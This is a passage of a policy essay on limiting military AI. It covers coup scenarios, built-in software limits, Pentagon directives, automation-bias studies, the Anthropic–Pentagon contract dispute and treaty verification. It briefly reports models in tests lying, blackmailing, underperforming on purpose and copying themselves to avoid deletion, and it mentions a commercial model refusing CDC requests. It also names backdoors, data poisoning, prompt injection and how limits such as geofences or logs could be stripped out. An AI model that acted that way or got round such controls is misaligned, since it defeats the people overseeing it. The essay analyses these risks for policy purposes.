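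Other tasks, such as cutting the power or removing the chips, need only people who can get into the building. An undefended data centre does not become harder to unplug as its models become more intelligent, unless they can use that intelligence to hide, mislead people or get someone to defend them.

The self-defeat argument is strong against a ban on all military AI, because such a ban would leave an army's networks and its defences against drones far too weak. It is much weaker against a ban on machines that choose human targets. An army could obey that ban and still use AI to protect its computers and shoot down missiles and drones.

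### An army that its own software could turn

Advocates of restriction can answer that an army full of AI may be weaker against a rogue system than an army without it. Much of the evidence comes from people who want armed forces to adopt AI. Scharre, who wants the Pentagon to adopt AI faster, lists several ways an enemy could corrupt its systems. The enemy could poison a model's training data or build in a backdoor, a hidden weakness to exploit later. It could also plant false information where the model will find it, even without access to the system.

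Scharre also warns that a very capable model might secretly work against its own users, which he calls a new kind of insider threat. In tests, models have lied, tried to blackmail people, underperformed on purpose and tried to copy themselves to avoid deletion. This risk is a particular problem for an army that wants to use AI against a rogue AI, as in one of RAND's last resorts, because the army's AI might have the same fault as the rogue one.

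In 2017 Bogosian expected capable military machines to be hard to subvert, because a machine that could reason about orders and the rules of war as well as a soldier would probably be just as suspicious of a strange command. Language models can discuss the laws of war at length, but they remain vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the text that a model reads. Better models may become harder to fool, but so far general ability has not been enough to protect them.

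Connections between machines give attackers further openings. An essay in Responsible Statecraft argues that any networked weapon can already be defeated remotely, and that a future American force might be disabled before it reached the battlefield. Networked weapons have this weakness even without AI, but AI adds to it. The British assessment that calls keeping pace with AI critical also predicts that the growing use of AI will give attackers more to exploit.

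The choice of supplier also matters. If an army's planning software runs on the same company's model as the civilian system that has gone wrong, both may fail together. The government might also need to control the company itself. Forethought worries that AI firms could use their position as suppliers to escape oversight.

The argument that AI can weaken an army is strongest against automating command and weapons, because a system that passes on every order or controls the weapons could disable the whole force or turn it against the government. The argument gives little reason to keep AI out of network defence, since an army can still use its rifles if a program that looks for intruders fails.

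### Precision and soldiers' lives

Supporters of military AI also argue on humanitarian grounds that more accurate weapons could kill fewer bystanders and that sending robots in place of soldiers could save soldiers' lives. The claim about accuracy is contested, and a report republished by The Republic of Agora (2025) says only that AI "putatively" offers precision and speed.

There is some evidence from Ukraine that autonomy makes drone attacks cheaper. In a 2025 study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, Kateryna Bondar reported that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10-20 percent to about 70-80 percent. At those rates, an army needs one or two drones for each hit instead of five to ten. Founders Pledge puts the cost of killing a Russian soldier with a Ukrainian drone at around $1,000, not far above Aguirre's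 $400. Many drones in Ukraine still have human pilots, so the $1,000 figure is better evidence that drones are cheap than that autonomy makes them cheap.

A hit rate includes strikes on civilians when the attacker targets them. In May 2025 a UN commission of inquiry found that Russian forces had used drones to attack civilians in Kherson province, and it judged the killings to be crimes against humanity. The operators could see their victims on camera. Accuracy can reduce accidental deaths, but it also helps an attacker who wants to kill civilians. Because people were flying these drones, the case also supports Bogosian's point that human control does not prevent atrocities.

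Total civilian deaths also depend on the number of strikes. In Gaza, according to Founders Pledge, AI let the Israeli military identify and strike targets hundreds of times faster than before. If AI halved the civilian deaths from each strike, but an army then carried out ten times as many strikes, total civilian deaths would be five times as high.

Among weapons in long use, Bogosian's best example is Phalanx, an automatic gun that defends ships against missiles. He counted two people killed in Phalanx accidents. He estimated that with manual guns, four ships that suffered attacks or collisions would have carried 36 more sailors in total, and that 2.5 of those sailors would have died. The difference is half a death, and it depends on his guess about how many manual guns the ships would have needed. But the example shows that taking people off a ship can save lives even if the machine that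 replaces them makes mistakes.

For whole wars, he compares the soldiers' lives saved with the deaths from any additional wars. If civilians make up half of all deaths and both sides replace every soldier with a machine, the number of wars would have to more than double before total deaths rose. If civilians make up three quarters, an increase of more than a third would be enough. On his figures, the civilian share was 0.3 percent in the Falklands in 1982 and more than 70 percent in Kosovo. He thinks such large increases in the number of wars are unlikely, and he points out that nobody wants to ban body armour on the grounds that it makes war less politically damaging.

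The expected saving in lives looks much smaller when only one side has robots. Bogosian cites about 4,800 coalition deaths in the Iraq War, against 35,000 Iraqi combatants and 100,000 civilians. If robots had replaced every coalition soldier and nothing else had changed, total deaths would have fallen by about 3 percent. A 4 percent increase in the number of such wars would cancel that gain. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, expect it to become politically easier to attack a weaker country, because fewer of the attacker's own soldiers would die. Bogosian argues that some interventions do good, so making them easier is not always bad. Whether it is bad depends on which wars a government chooses, and his argument about accuracy cannot settle that.

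Bogosian's own estimate of the benefit is also fragile. He told Aguirre that about 87,000 people a year were dying in conflicts involving states. If automation cut this by a quarter, it would save roughly 650,000 lives over three decades. For nuclear war, he used averages of four billion deaths and a 10 percent chance over the next few decades. On those numbers, the weapons would cause as many expected deaths as they prevented if they raised the chance of nuclear war from 10 percent to about 10.02 percent. Bogosian thought Aguirre exaggerated how much they would raise it, but he came to accept that this risk mattered much more than some of the direct effects on casualties.

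## Letting militaries automate under built-in limits

Bogosian would let an army automate as long as its machines could not fight at home. Forethought takes a similar middle position in its 2026 paper on government use of AI. It expects governments to deploy the most powerful AI in their armed forces in any case, so it wants to rebuild the checks that soldiers used to provide, partly in law and partly in the software. Forethought concedes that some of these rules would slow adoption, but it prefers rules that reduce military capability only a little, because a democracy also has to survive its foreign rivals.

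Most of the proposals are only a line or two long, so an example helps show how they would work. Suppose a president who has lost an election orders the army to stop Congress from meeting to count the electoral votes. The army has 10,000 armed drones and ground robots, and an AI system turns orders into plans and sends them to the machines. In a human army, the order would pass through many people who could refuse or stall, as soldiers did in Seoul.

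### An order to close Congress

The check most like a soldier's conscience is law-following AI, which developers would train to obey the law and not just its instructions. Such a system should refuse to plan an operation against Congress, but a careful president would disguise the operation as a lawful one. American law generally keeps the army out of police work, but the Insurrection Act lets a president send troops against a rebellion and leaves much of the judgement to him. He could order the machines to protect the Capitol from an armed uprising and give them false intelligence reports of one. The AI would have to work out that he was lying, perhaps with no information except what his government gave it.

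Forethought leaves several questions open, including which laws the AI should follow and how it should judge whether an action would break them. A narrower rule would only forbid AI from helping to undermine the constitutional order. More people could probably agree on that rule, but the president's cover story would fool an AI that followed it too. Developers also have to keep the AI from refusing lawful orders too often, because an army would soon want to get rid of software that did.

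A cap on the autonomous force that one person can command would make the president depend on more people. If nobody could direct more than 500 machines, he would need at least 20 officers to use a force of 10,000. This works only if he cannot send orders to the machines himself. And if 500 machines are enough to hold the Capitol, he needs only the most loyal officer. The cap therefore has to be smaller than the force that could carry out a coup, and nobody has a reliable way to calculate how large that force is.

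The United States is moving towards a single command for autonomous weapons. On 30 September 2026, Secretary Hegseth ordered his department to prepare an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The president could create the command himself and notify Congress within 60 days, though the Senate would have to confirm its four-star commander. Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a December memo set near-term deadlines for the work. A single command would make a cap on what one officer can launch more important, although a command that buys machines and trains their crews need not let one officer launch them all. The cap would be easier to write in now than after the command exists.

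Under shared authorisation, the machines would not move until several people had approved the order, such as three of five officials who each held a code. If the president had appointed all five, he could replace those who refused, as the Chinese leadership replaced General Xu in 1989, though this would take time and might alert others. The check would be stronger if some officials, such as a judge, did not answer to the president. But a law that let a judge block a military order would probably face a court challenge, because the Constitution makes the president commander-in-chief.

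A geofence is software that keeps a machine from operating outside a permitted area. If a geofence kept military robots from arming themselves on American soil, a president who wanted troops at the Capitol would have to send human soldiers. The rule Bogosian supported, that weapons must refuse to target their own country's people, is harder to build because a machine can determine its own location much more easily than a person's identity. But armies train at home and defend their own bases, so the geofence would need exceptions. The president could order broader ones, or a technician could feed the machines a false location. The geofence would also stop the army from using its robots against a rogue AI in a domestic data centre, so people would have to do that instead.

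Forethought also wants the government to log everything its AI does and to treat the logs as federal records, which officials cannot simply delete. Software would report suspicious activity to a congressional committee or to a body like the secret court that oversees foreign-intelligence surveillance. A report that arrived while the AI was still planning might give members of Congress a few hours to meet elsewhere and warn the public, but one that arrived after the robots had surrounded the building would mostly help prosecutors. Forethought expects AI to be easier to audit than officials, because models write out much of their reasoning and other AI can search the records. A plotter would look for a system that kept no log. The company that built the model might not notice the plot either, since government contracts often forbid it to keep any data.

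### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The United States' existing rule on autonomous weapons is an internal Pentagon policy, Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and rewritten in January 2023. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, the management professor Michael Santoro points out that the directive does not prohibit autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop for every attack. It also leaves open at what stage people should exercise that judgment.

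The directive's main safeguard is a review. Three senior officials must approve most new kinds of autonomous weapon before development begins, and senior officials review them again before they enter service. Some kinds are exempt, including supervised systems that protect a base or ship from sudden attack, and the deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need. All these officials serve under the president. The review is also meant to catch weapons that malfunction or attack the wrong target, so a robot that would reliably carry out an order to close Congress could pass it. Forethought adds that no rules specifically cover general-purpose models in the armed forces, although these models might eventually command battalions.

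Pressure to change the directive grew in 2026. The Pentagon asked Congress to raise the budget of its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group from $225 million to $55 billion. At a Senate hearing in May, Under Secretary Emil Michael said that the directive "absolutely needs updating" and should change more often, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon's $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. He gave the example of a space-based interceptor that would have to hit a Chinese missile within 90 seconds of launch. Michael has a point about missile defence, where a person would have almost no time to help, but his example gives no reason to relax the rules for machines that attack people.

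In April the Pentagon had already approved a revised doctrine on choosing targets, which foresees moving from people starting each action to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries Bloomberg's reporting, adds that the doctrine calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not supply them. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. That reply can be consistent with the doctrine, because the doctrine's chapter on AI is about the future.

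In June a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomous weapons, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*. That period ended in September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new directive since, so the 2023 text is probably still in force. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the 2023 text's basic terms need an update because nobody can agree on what counts as an autonomous weapon.

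Forethought's main objection to relying on the directive is that the government could rescind it at any time. The Pentagon's leaders can replace it without a vote or a public debate, whereas a president needs a majority in both houses of Congress to repeal a statute. Courts can also enforce a statute, and it can give soldiers firmer legal ground for refusing an order. Congress could still weaken the statute later, and a president could ignore it and wait for somebody to sue. But in the example, the president is trying to close Congress, so he would have to break the law openly or persuade that same Congress to change it.

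### Five seconds to decide

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US advocacy group, proposed such a statute in April 2026. It would give a person at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon could make a lethal attack. Commanders could waive the delay if a mission required it, but they would have to notify Congress. Defensive systems that must respond without delay would be exempt. ARI wants human approval to be the default, so that anyone who removes it has to give a reason.

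The number comes from research on how quickly people understand a situation. According to ARI, people need at least about three seconds to build a minimal understanding, and their understanding keeps improving until about seven seconds. One of the two studies ARI cites tested drivers of automated cars in a laboratory, so it is only a rough guide to combat.

The Patriot accidents of 2003 suggest that five seconds is too short. In the first, a crew shot down a British Tornado less than ten seconds after it was detected, and ARI itself doubts that anyone can assess and override a machine's recommendation in ten seconds or less. The army then kept its launchers on standby so that firing required an extra human step. Before the second accident, an officer ordered the launchers to ready status, and either did not know or did not remember that this would make them fire automatically. More time would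 have helped him only if he had understood what his order would do.

ARI accepts that five seconds is a minimum and that operators also need training and clear displays. It would require suppliers to prove a system's reliability before they win a contract. They would also have to state in a standard document what data they trained the system on, how it fails and where not to use it. Project Maven shows why this could be useful. Its image recognition was trained on data from American operations in Afghanistan, and it was of little use when Russia invaded Ukraine until the military added satellite images of Ukraine.

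Neither measure would do much to stop a coup. An operator loyal to the coup's leaders needs far less than five seconds to approve an unlawful attack, and the waiver is up to commanders, who may be involved themselves. Still, the required document could state that a weapon is not approved for use against civilians at home, and an officer who wanted to refuse could cite it.

In June, Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the Senate's annual defence bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*). The effect of such a provision depends largely on how it defines authority, because a commander who launches a thousand drones with one order has arguably exercised it.

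The Senate Armed Services Committee approved the bill by 18 votes to 9, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*. The bill affirms human authority, but it would also allow a separate command for autonomous systems, which could concentrate control of the machines. In July, Senate Democrats blocked debate because of the war with Iran and the size of the budget. Eight days later, the House passed its own version with a programme for reporting AI failures, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The final text was still unsettled in October, when the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged Congress to put robust limits in it.

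### How well do people check a machine?

All these rules assume that a person who sees a machine's recommendation will sometimes reject it. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when it is wrong, could make that person's approval worthless. The best direct evidence on future officers comes from *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), which tested 236 cadets at West Point in May 2025. It compared them with 702 people aged 25 or under, from nine countries and with some university education, who had taken the same test in 2022.

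Each person had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then gave an opinion, which was right or wrong at random, and the person could change the answer. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9 percent of trials and the public group in 9.0 percent. Those percentages include trials in which the AI was right. In trials with wrong advice, the rates were 8.3 percent for the cadets and 18.2 percent for the public, after adjusting for differences such as age and skill at the task.

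At the cadets' rate, if an AI made 20 mistakes in 1,000 recommendations, people would approve one or two of the 20. Human review would then be a useful check on unintended errors. But the AI in the experiment was wrong about half the time. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people wrongly accept a machine's output more often when it is consistently accurate, so officers who had worked with a reliable system for months might approve more of its mistakes than the cadets did.

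The researchers also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 44 to 45 percent of trials, which they call algorithm aversion. This probably overstates people's distrust. Judging by the number of trials, the researchers appear to have counted everyone who kept their answer after receiving correct advice, including people who were already right.

Cadets also changed their answers almost twice as often when the researchers described an adviser as extensively tested as when they described it as still in testing (8.5 percent against 4.6 percent). The description had nothing to do with whether the advice was right. The researchers see this as a healthy response to evidence of reliability, and it would be if the descriptions were honest. But someone plotting to seize power who controlled the test reports could use the same trust to get bad recommendations approved.

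Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training may explain why the cadets did better. Their data cannot show this, because knowledge of AI did not predict who made fewer mistakes once they controlled for the other differences. An earlier experiment on 9,000 adults, which supplied the public group, suggests that a little training could even backfire (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*). People who knew almost nothing about AI were slightly averse to its advice, while those who knew a little relied on it too much. The excess trust levelled off among those who knew most.

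Santoro goes further in his West Point essay and calls real-time override "structurally fragile". He imagines soldiers who have been warned of a threat involving a white van. When one appears, they have to judge from its movements and surroundings whether to attack. Santoro argues that if these clues are reliable enough to guide a soldier, engineers can build them into a model, and if they are not, a tired soldier's intuition is no better than the model. He wants commanders to decide in advance how much risk of killing civilians they will accept to stop a real attack. People in the field would then watch for signs that the whole system was failing, without second-guessing each shot.

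Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, agrees that a human in the loop can create a false sense of security. She cites F/A-18 pilots, who keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch because the computer flies that part more safely. The pilots still watch closely and remain responsible.

These arguments are persuasive when a person has no more information than the machine and the same goal. They are less persuasive when an order is unlawful. An officer whom the president sends to close Congress may know who won the election. The machines may be working as designed, so someone watching only for technical faults would see nothing wrong. Santoro's view also gives more power to the people who design the system and set its limits, so a government would have to check them as carefully as it once checked its generals.

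The number of people involved matters too. Kahn and colleagues report that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using the Maven Smart System, needed only 20 people for targeting work that had taken more than 2,000 in the Iraq war. Even if all 20 were excellent judges, a plotter would have about a hundredth as many people to persuade or replace.

### Refusing before the mission starts

Defenders of built-in limits can reply that critics should look for refusal earlier than the last few seconds. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes real-time control from prior control, which people exercise before the moral problem arises. It cites an analysis that divides military decisions into 24 stages, from going to war to carrying out an attack. At the early stages people have time to deliberate, but they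 know less about what the machines will encounter. The researchers would therefore settle as many moral questions as possible in advance and keep real-time control for late changes.

Requiring an officer to authorise an operation in advance works better against a coup than against a mistaken strike. A coup's targets, such as the Capitol, are fixed, so an officer asked to authorise the operation the night before has time to read the order, call a lawyer and ask other commanders what they have heard. A law could require a stated legal basis for every armed domestic mission and protect an officer who refused from immediate dismissal, so that refusal no longer depended on a technician watching a screen.

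The president's best response would be to hide the mission's purpose. He could ask for robots to guard Congress during a protest, get approval given in good faith, and change their orders once they were in place. The software would have to treat a new purpose as a new mission and wait for fresh approval. In a real emergency, people could die during that delay, so officials would want an exception. That exception would become the easiest way to misuse the machines, and ARI's waiver has the same weakness.

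### Who can change the software?

People who want to keep AI out of the armed forces altogether object to all these proposals because whoever controls the software can remove the limits, however many there are. This objection follows from Jordan's fear of an army that serves whoever owns the controls. A soldier's reluctance to fire on a crowd comes from years of upbringing, friendships and training, so no commander can remove it overnight. But in the example, the president could tell a few technicians to install a model without the legal training, raise the cap, redraw the fence and switch off the logs. A rogue AI that broke into the same system could make these changes without the technicians.

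People are likely to strip limits out of AI. Michael told the Senate that Chinese developers copy American models cheaply and remove the guardrails. He was warning about a rival and gave no details, but a government that already has a model would find it easier to remove them. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over limits on how the company's models are used also suggests that armed forces will resist restrictions they did not choose.

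The best defence of the middle position is that engineers can make removing the limits slow and easy to notice. A phone will normally reject an update that lacks its maker's digital signature. A weapon could likewise reject software that lacked signatures from, say, the army, an independent inspectorate and a court. Engineers could put the cap and the geofence on separate chips, so that changing them would mean opening each machine. A president with two days to act could hardly refit thousands of robots without anyone noticing, and the workers he needed could refuse. But no army seems to have tested such a design against its own government. A ruler with several years and a compliant legislature could also replace the inspectors and order machines without the chips.

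A ban on military AI has a similar weakness, since a determined government could repeal or ignore it. But the government would then have to build a robot army, which takes years and is hard to hide. If the robots are already in service and restricted only by software, a usurper might be able to remove the restrictions in a few hours.

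## Can military AI be held back while civilian AI advances?

The dual-use objection to this proposal holds that if armed forces can adopt commercial models, obstructing military research delays their use of AI but does not remove the capability. Civilian companies would keep improving their models while a ban on military AI was in place. If the government then reversed the ban, the armed forces could buy those models or, in an emergency, seize them.

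How much the objection matters depends on how long an army would need to adapt a civilian model. An army can use AI for a task once civilian developers have produced a suitable model and the army has adapted it, and the proposal lengthens only the adaptation. Nuclear experts use the term "breakout time" for a similar interval, the time a state would need to make enough material for a bomb after deciding to build one. If adapting a model took five years, courts, legislators and voters would have time to react to a ruler who broke the ban, but if it took a weekend, they would not, and the ban would protect people only as long as the ruler obeyed it.

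### What an army can take off the shelf

Civilian AI can be adapted most quickly for military desk work. A model that can search a company's contracts can also search intercepted messages, and one that writes software for a bank can write it for an air force. People familiar with the Pentagon's use of Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose model, told the BBC that it was a critical tool for sorting large amounts of information and that the military also used it in operations against Iran (MyJoyOnline, *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*).

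Planning seems to transfer well too. Palantir runs the Pentagon's Maven Smart System. Its chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, claims that preparing 1,000 strikes in a day used to take 50 people two weeks and now takes one person four hours, Clubic's *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* reports. Assuming 40-hour weeks, that would cut the labour required by a factor of 1,000. Palantir sells the system, so the figure needs independent confirmation.

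Hacking may be the most important skill that armies can get from civilian companies. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" cyber level. Under the company's 2025 framework, a model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal. Military cyber units exist to do this kind of work, and a ban on military research would not have stopped OpenAI from building Astra.

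The classification is OpenAI's own judgement of what the model could do. A military unit would still need to know which enemy systems matter and how to reach them. OpenAI also limited the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, so ordinary customers cannot buy them. But a government can put pressure on a company in ways that other customers cannot, as happened to Anthropic in February.

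Bureaucracy and security rules hold military AI back somewhat without any ban, even for desk work. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, Vincent (2026) quotes a US official who pays for Claude at home and does in 20 minutes what would take four hours on government systems. The official could not build agents on the Pentagon's own platform, GenAI.mil, or connect it to an inbox.

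Putting AI into a weapon takes much more military work. A drone that finds its own targets must run its software on a small, light chip, often without a radio link, and engineers must connect that chip to the sensors, the flight controls and the warhead. The software must also learn from pictures of camouflaged vehicles in smoke and bad weather, which civilian companies have little reason to collect. Maven's trouble with Ukrainian terrain shows how much such data matters. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* warns that a system trained on many landscapes may still fail in the tropics if its developers tested it only in temperate Europe, and that such failures are hard to detect in peacetime. Secret work also needs approved computers and suppliers, and Anthropic spent 18 months in vetting before it received a top-secret clearance.

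Some of these barriers are getting lower. Companies that make delivery drones and driverless cars work on many of the same navigation and recognition problems as armies do, and an army will have less left to develop once civilian robots can move reliably through a crowded building. Developers also publish the weights of some models, which anyone can copy and retrain. Reuters reported in 2024 that Chinese researchers with military links had built an intelligence tool, ChatBIT, on Meta's Llama, although Meta's licence banned military use.

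The dual-use objection is weakest for machines that would replace soldiers outside a parliament, because they need the most development specifically for military use. A ban could keep those machines years away, but it would do much less to delay AI for planning, hacking and the surveillance of disloyal officers.

### What Anthropic refused

Anthropic tried by contract to stop the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The fullest record is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which quotes emails and public statements from both sides. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. By January 2026 the company's terms for the military allowed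 foreign-intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but still ruled out those two uses.

In the autumn of 2025, the Department of War told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such warfare. Anthropic also believed that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

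Secretary Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, called the concerns "understandable" and gave him three days to agree. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would declare it a risk to the military's supply chain, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The judge later pointed out that Hegseth had threatened to treat Anthropic both as a danger to national security and as essential to it.

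Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology and gave departments such as Hegseth's six months to phase it out. Hegseth barred all military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. The government later conceded that this step had no basis in statute, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic v. DoW*. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under a law Congress wrote to deal with sabotage by adversaries.

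The Department's main technical argument was that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. The company answered with evidence that it cannot see the military's prompts, alter an installed model or switch it off, and the government did not rebut this. This lack of access also meant that Anthropic could not check whether the Pentagon was respecting the two limits. According to Clubic, Amodei said in June that he did not know whether Claude had played a part in an American strike on a school in Minab, Iran. The strike killed at least 123 children, according to Bloomberg.

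A limit in a contract is only a promise by the customer. A limit that developers train into a model is harder to ignore, because it stays in the model even on a classified network. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. An army that depended on a model with such refusals would have to retrain it, replace it or get the developer to change it.

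### Two courts and several replacements

On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond. She also found that the law on sabotage did not cover a supplier's disagreement over terms. But she left the Department free to choose another supplier.

On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the government in a case about a second designation, made under a different statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse national-security tasks. Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority did not doubt the company's good intentions but thought them irrelevant.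 The government had by then dropped its claim that Anthropic could interfere with an installed model. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the judges thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates.

If this ruling stands, developers who train a model to refuse requests may give the Pentagon a legal reason to exclude them, although such refusals are the strongest kind of limit a supplier can set. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that seventeen former national security officials asked the court to reconsider. They argued that no company can promise safe products if any safeguard the Department dislikes may lead to a designation.

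Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until the court agrees to rehear the case, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work.

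Accounts differ on how quickly the Department replaced Claude. Under Secretary Emil Michael told reporters on 10 September that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other models and that Maven's work had moved months earlier. The BBC's sources said in early October that Claude had still been in use the previous week and was embedded in Maven. Michael had an interest in making the change look easy, and some of the BBC's sources were contractors whose interests are unknown. On 5 October the Department announced that it had stopped using Anthropic's products, 39 days after its deadline. Sankar says the Department now relies on models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, and on models with public weights, such as Nvidia's Nemotron.

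The refusal seems to have delayed very little. The Pentagon kept using Claude while it installed the alternatives, so it had no obvious gap in its capabilities. Removing the model took more than seven months, but that time was spent expelling a supplier whose tools the military already had. Judge Lin's account of the facts does not show that the Pentagon was about to let Claude control a weapon, so the refusal may not have postponed either of the two forbidden uses at all.

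It may even have made the next refusal less effective. Michael said relying on one model was a mistake, and he now wants several because the leading developer changes so often. That fits Forethought's advice to buy from several suppliers, but it also lets an army replace any supplier that objects to an order.

### Google and Project Maven

Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) describes the dispute as a return to the tensions over Project Maven. In spring 2018, more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter asking the company to leave that project, and about a dozen resigned. In June, Google announced that it would let its contract expire the following year and published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons. That October, it dropped out of the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would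 fit those principles.

The Pentagon had months to find other companies before Google left. Google's withdrawal may still have slowed Maven by some months, since other contractors had to take over the work, but no public evidence shows how long the delay was. Palantir became Maven's most important supplier, and in 2024 it won a contract worth up to $480 million for the Maven Smart System. Seven years after Google's contract ended, the project was much larger. Google deleted its pledge on weapons in February 2025, and its models are now among those that have replaced Claude.

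In both cases the government found suppliers who would do the work. Refusals could delay military AI much more if every leading developer set the same limits. Some of their staff might support that, since employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief on Anthropic's side, but both companies still took the Pentagon's contracts. Even then, developers could not withdraw models whose weights are already public, so an army would probably use those somewhat weaker models instead.

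### What inspectors could see

States face a similar problem, because each may fear that a rival will secretly build the military AI it has given up itself. A treaty can reduce that fear if inspectors are likely to catch a breach, and some signs of military AI are physical. Satellites can see large data centres and test ranges. Inspectors on a base could count drones and control stations, watch exercises and compare the number of aircraft with the number of trained operators. They could also check whether a weapon has a radio link. Nobody can supervise a weapon after launch without such a link, though a weapon that has one may still be able to act alone.

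Software is much harder to count than missiles. Under their 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles, and inspectors could watch. An army can copy a program in seconds and hide it on a memory stick. The army can also show inspectors a drone that needs a pilot, then load different software after they leave.

Even with access to a weapon's software, inspectors could not be sure that it complied with a ban. Armies would hesitate to grant that access, because a rival who knew how the weapon recognises tanks could disguise its own. If the program is a neural network, an inspector cannot reliably predict what it will do in a new situation, even from the complete weights. A legal program can also be almost the same as an illegal one. A drone that follows a vehicle chosen by its operator already has to recognise and track vehicles, so an engineer might turn it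 into an autonomous weapon by removing the operator's choice.

Advanced chips are easier to monitor because few factories can make them. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips should occasionally save a fingerprint of the model they are training. Inspectors could then check a sample of chips against the developer's account of its work. This might reveal that a state had secretly trained a very large model, but it would not show whether the model was for military or civilian use. The method therefore suits limits on AI in general better than limits on military AI. A small targeting program might also need too few chips to be noticed.

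### Proof that a person decided

In 2013 Mark Gubrud and the German physicist Jürgen Altmann proposed checking individual attacks, which avoids inspecting the software. In outline, a system of this kind would work as follows:

1. During an attack, the weapon system records what the operator saw, which commands the operator gave and when. The record can include video of the operator at the controls.
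2. A computer puts the record through a hash function, a calculation that turns a file of any size into a short code. A change to a single frame of the video would produce a completely different code.
3. The army sends the code and the time of the attack to the treaty organisation but keeps the record. The organisation learns no secrets, because nobody can work out the record from the code.
4. The organisation later asks for the record of a particular attack, either after a complaint or at random.
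5. Inspectors repeat the calculation. If the result matches the code they already hold, the army has not changed the record since it sent the code.
6. The inspectors examine the record to see whether a person chose the target and ordered the attack.

The mathematics is the strongest part of the proposal. With a modern 256-bit hash function, someone trying altered records at random would need about 2^256 attempts (roughly 10^77) to find one that matched the original code. Inspectors would also need to check fairly few records. If an army had faked 5 percent of its records in ways that inspectors could recognise, a random sample of 60 would have about a 95 percent chance of including at least one fake (1 − 0.95^60).

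But a matching code proves only that the record is unchanged. An army could fake the video before calculating the code, so the rules would have to require the code within minutes of the attack, or tamper-resistant hardware inside the weapon would have to produce it. Even a genuine record might show an operator approving whatever the computer suggested. An army could also send no code for an autonomous attack. Inspectors would then need other evidence that the attack had happened, such as wreckage or radar data, but once they had it, the missing code would be suspicious.

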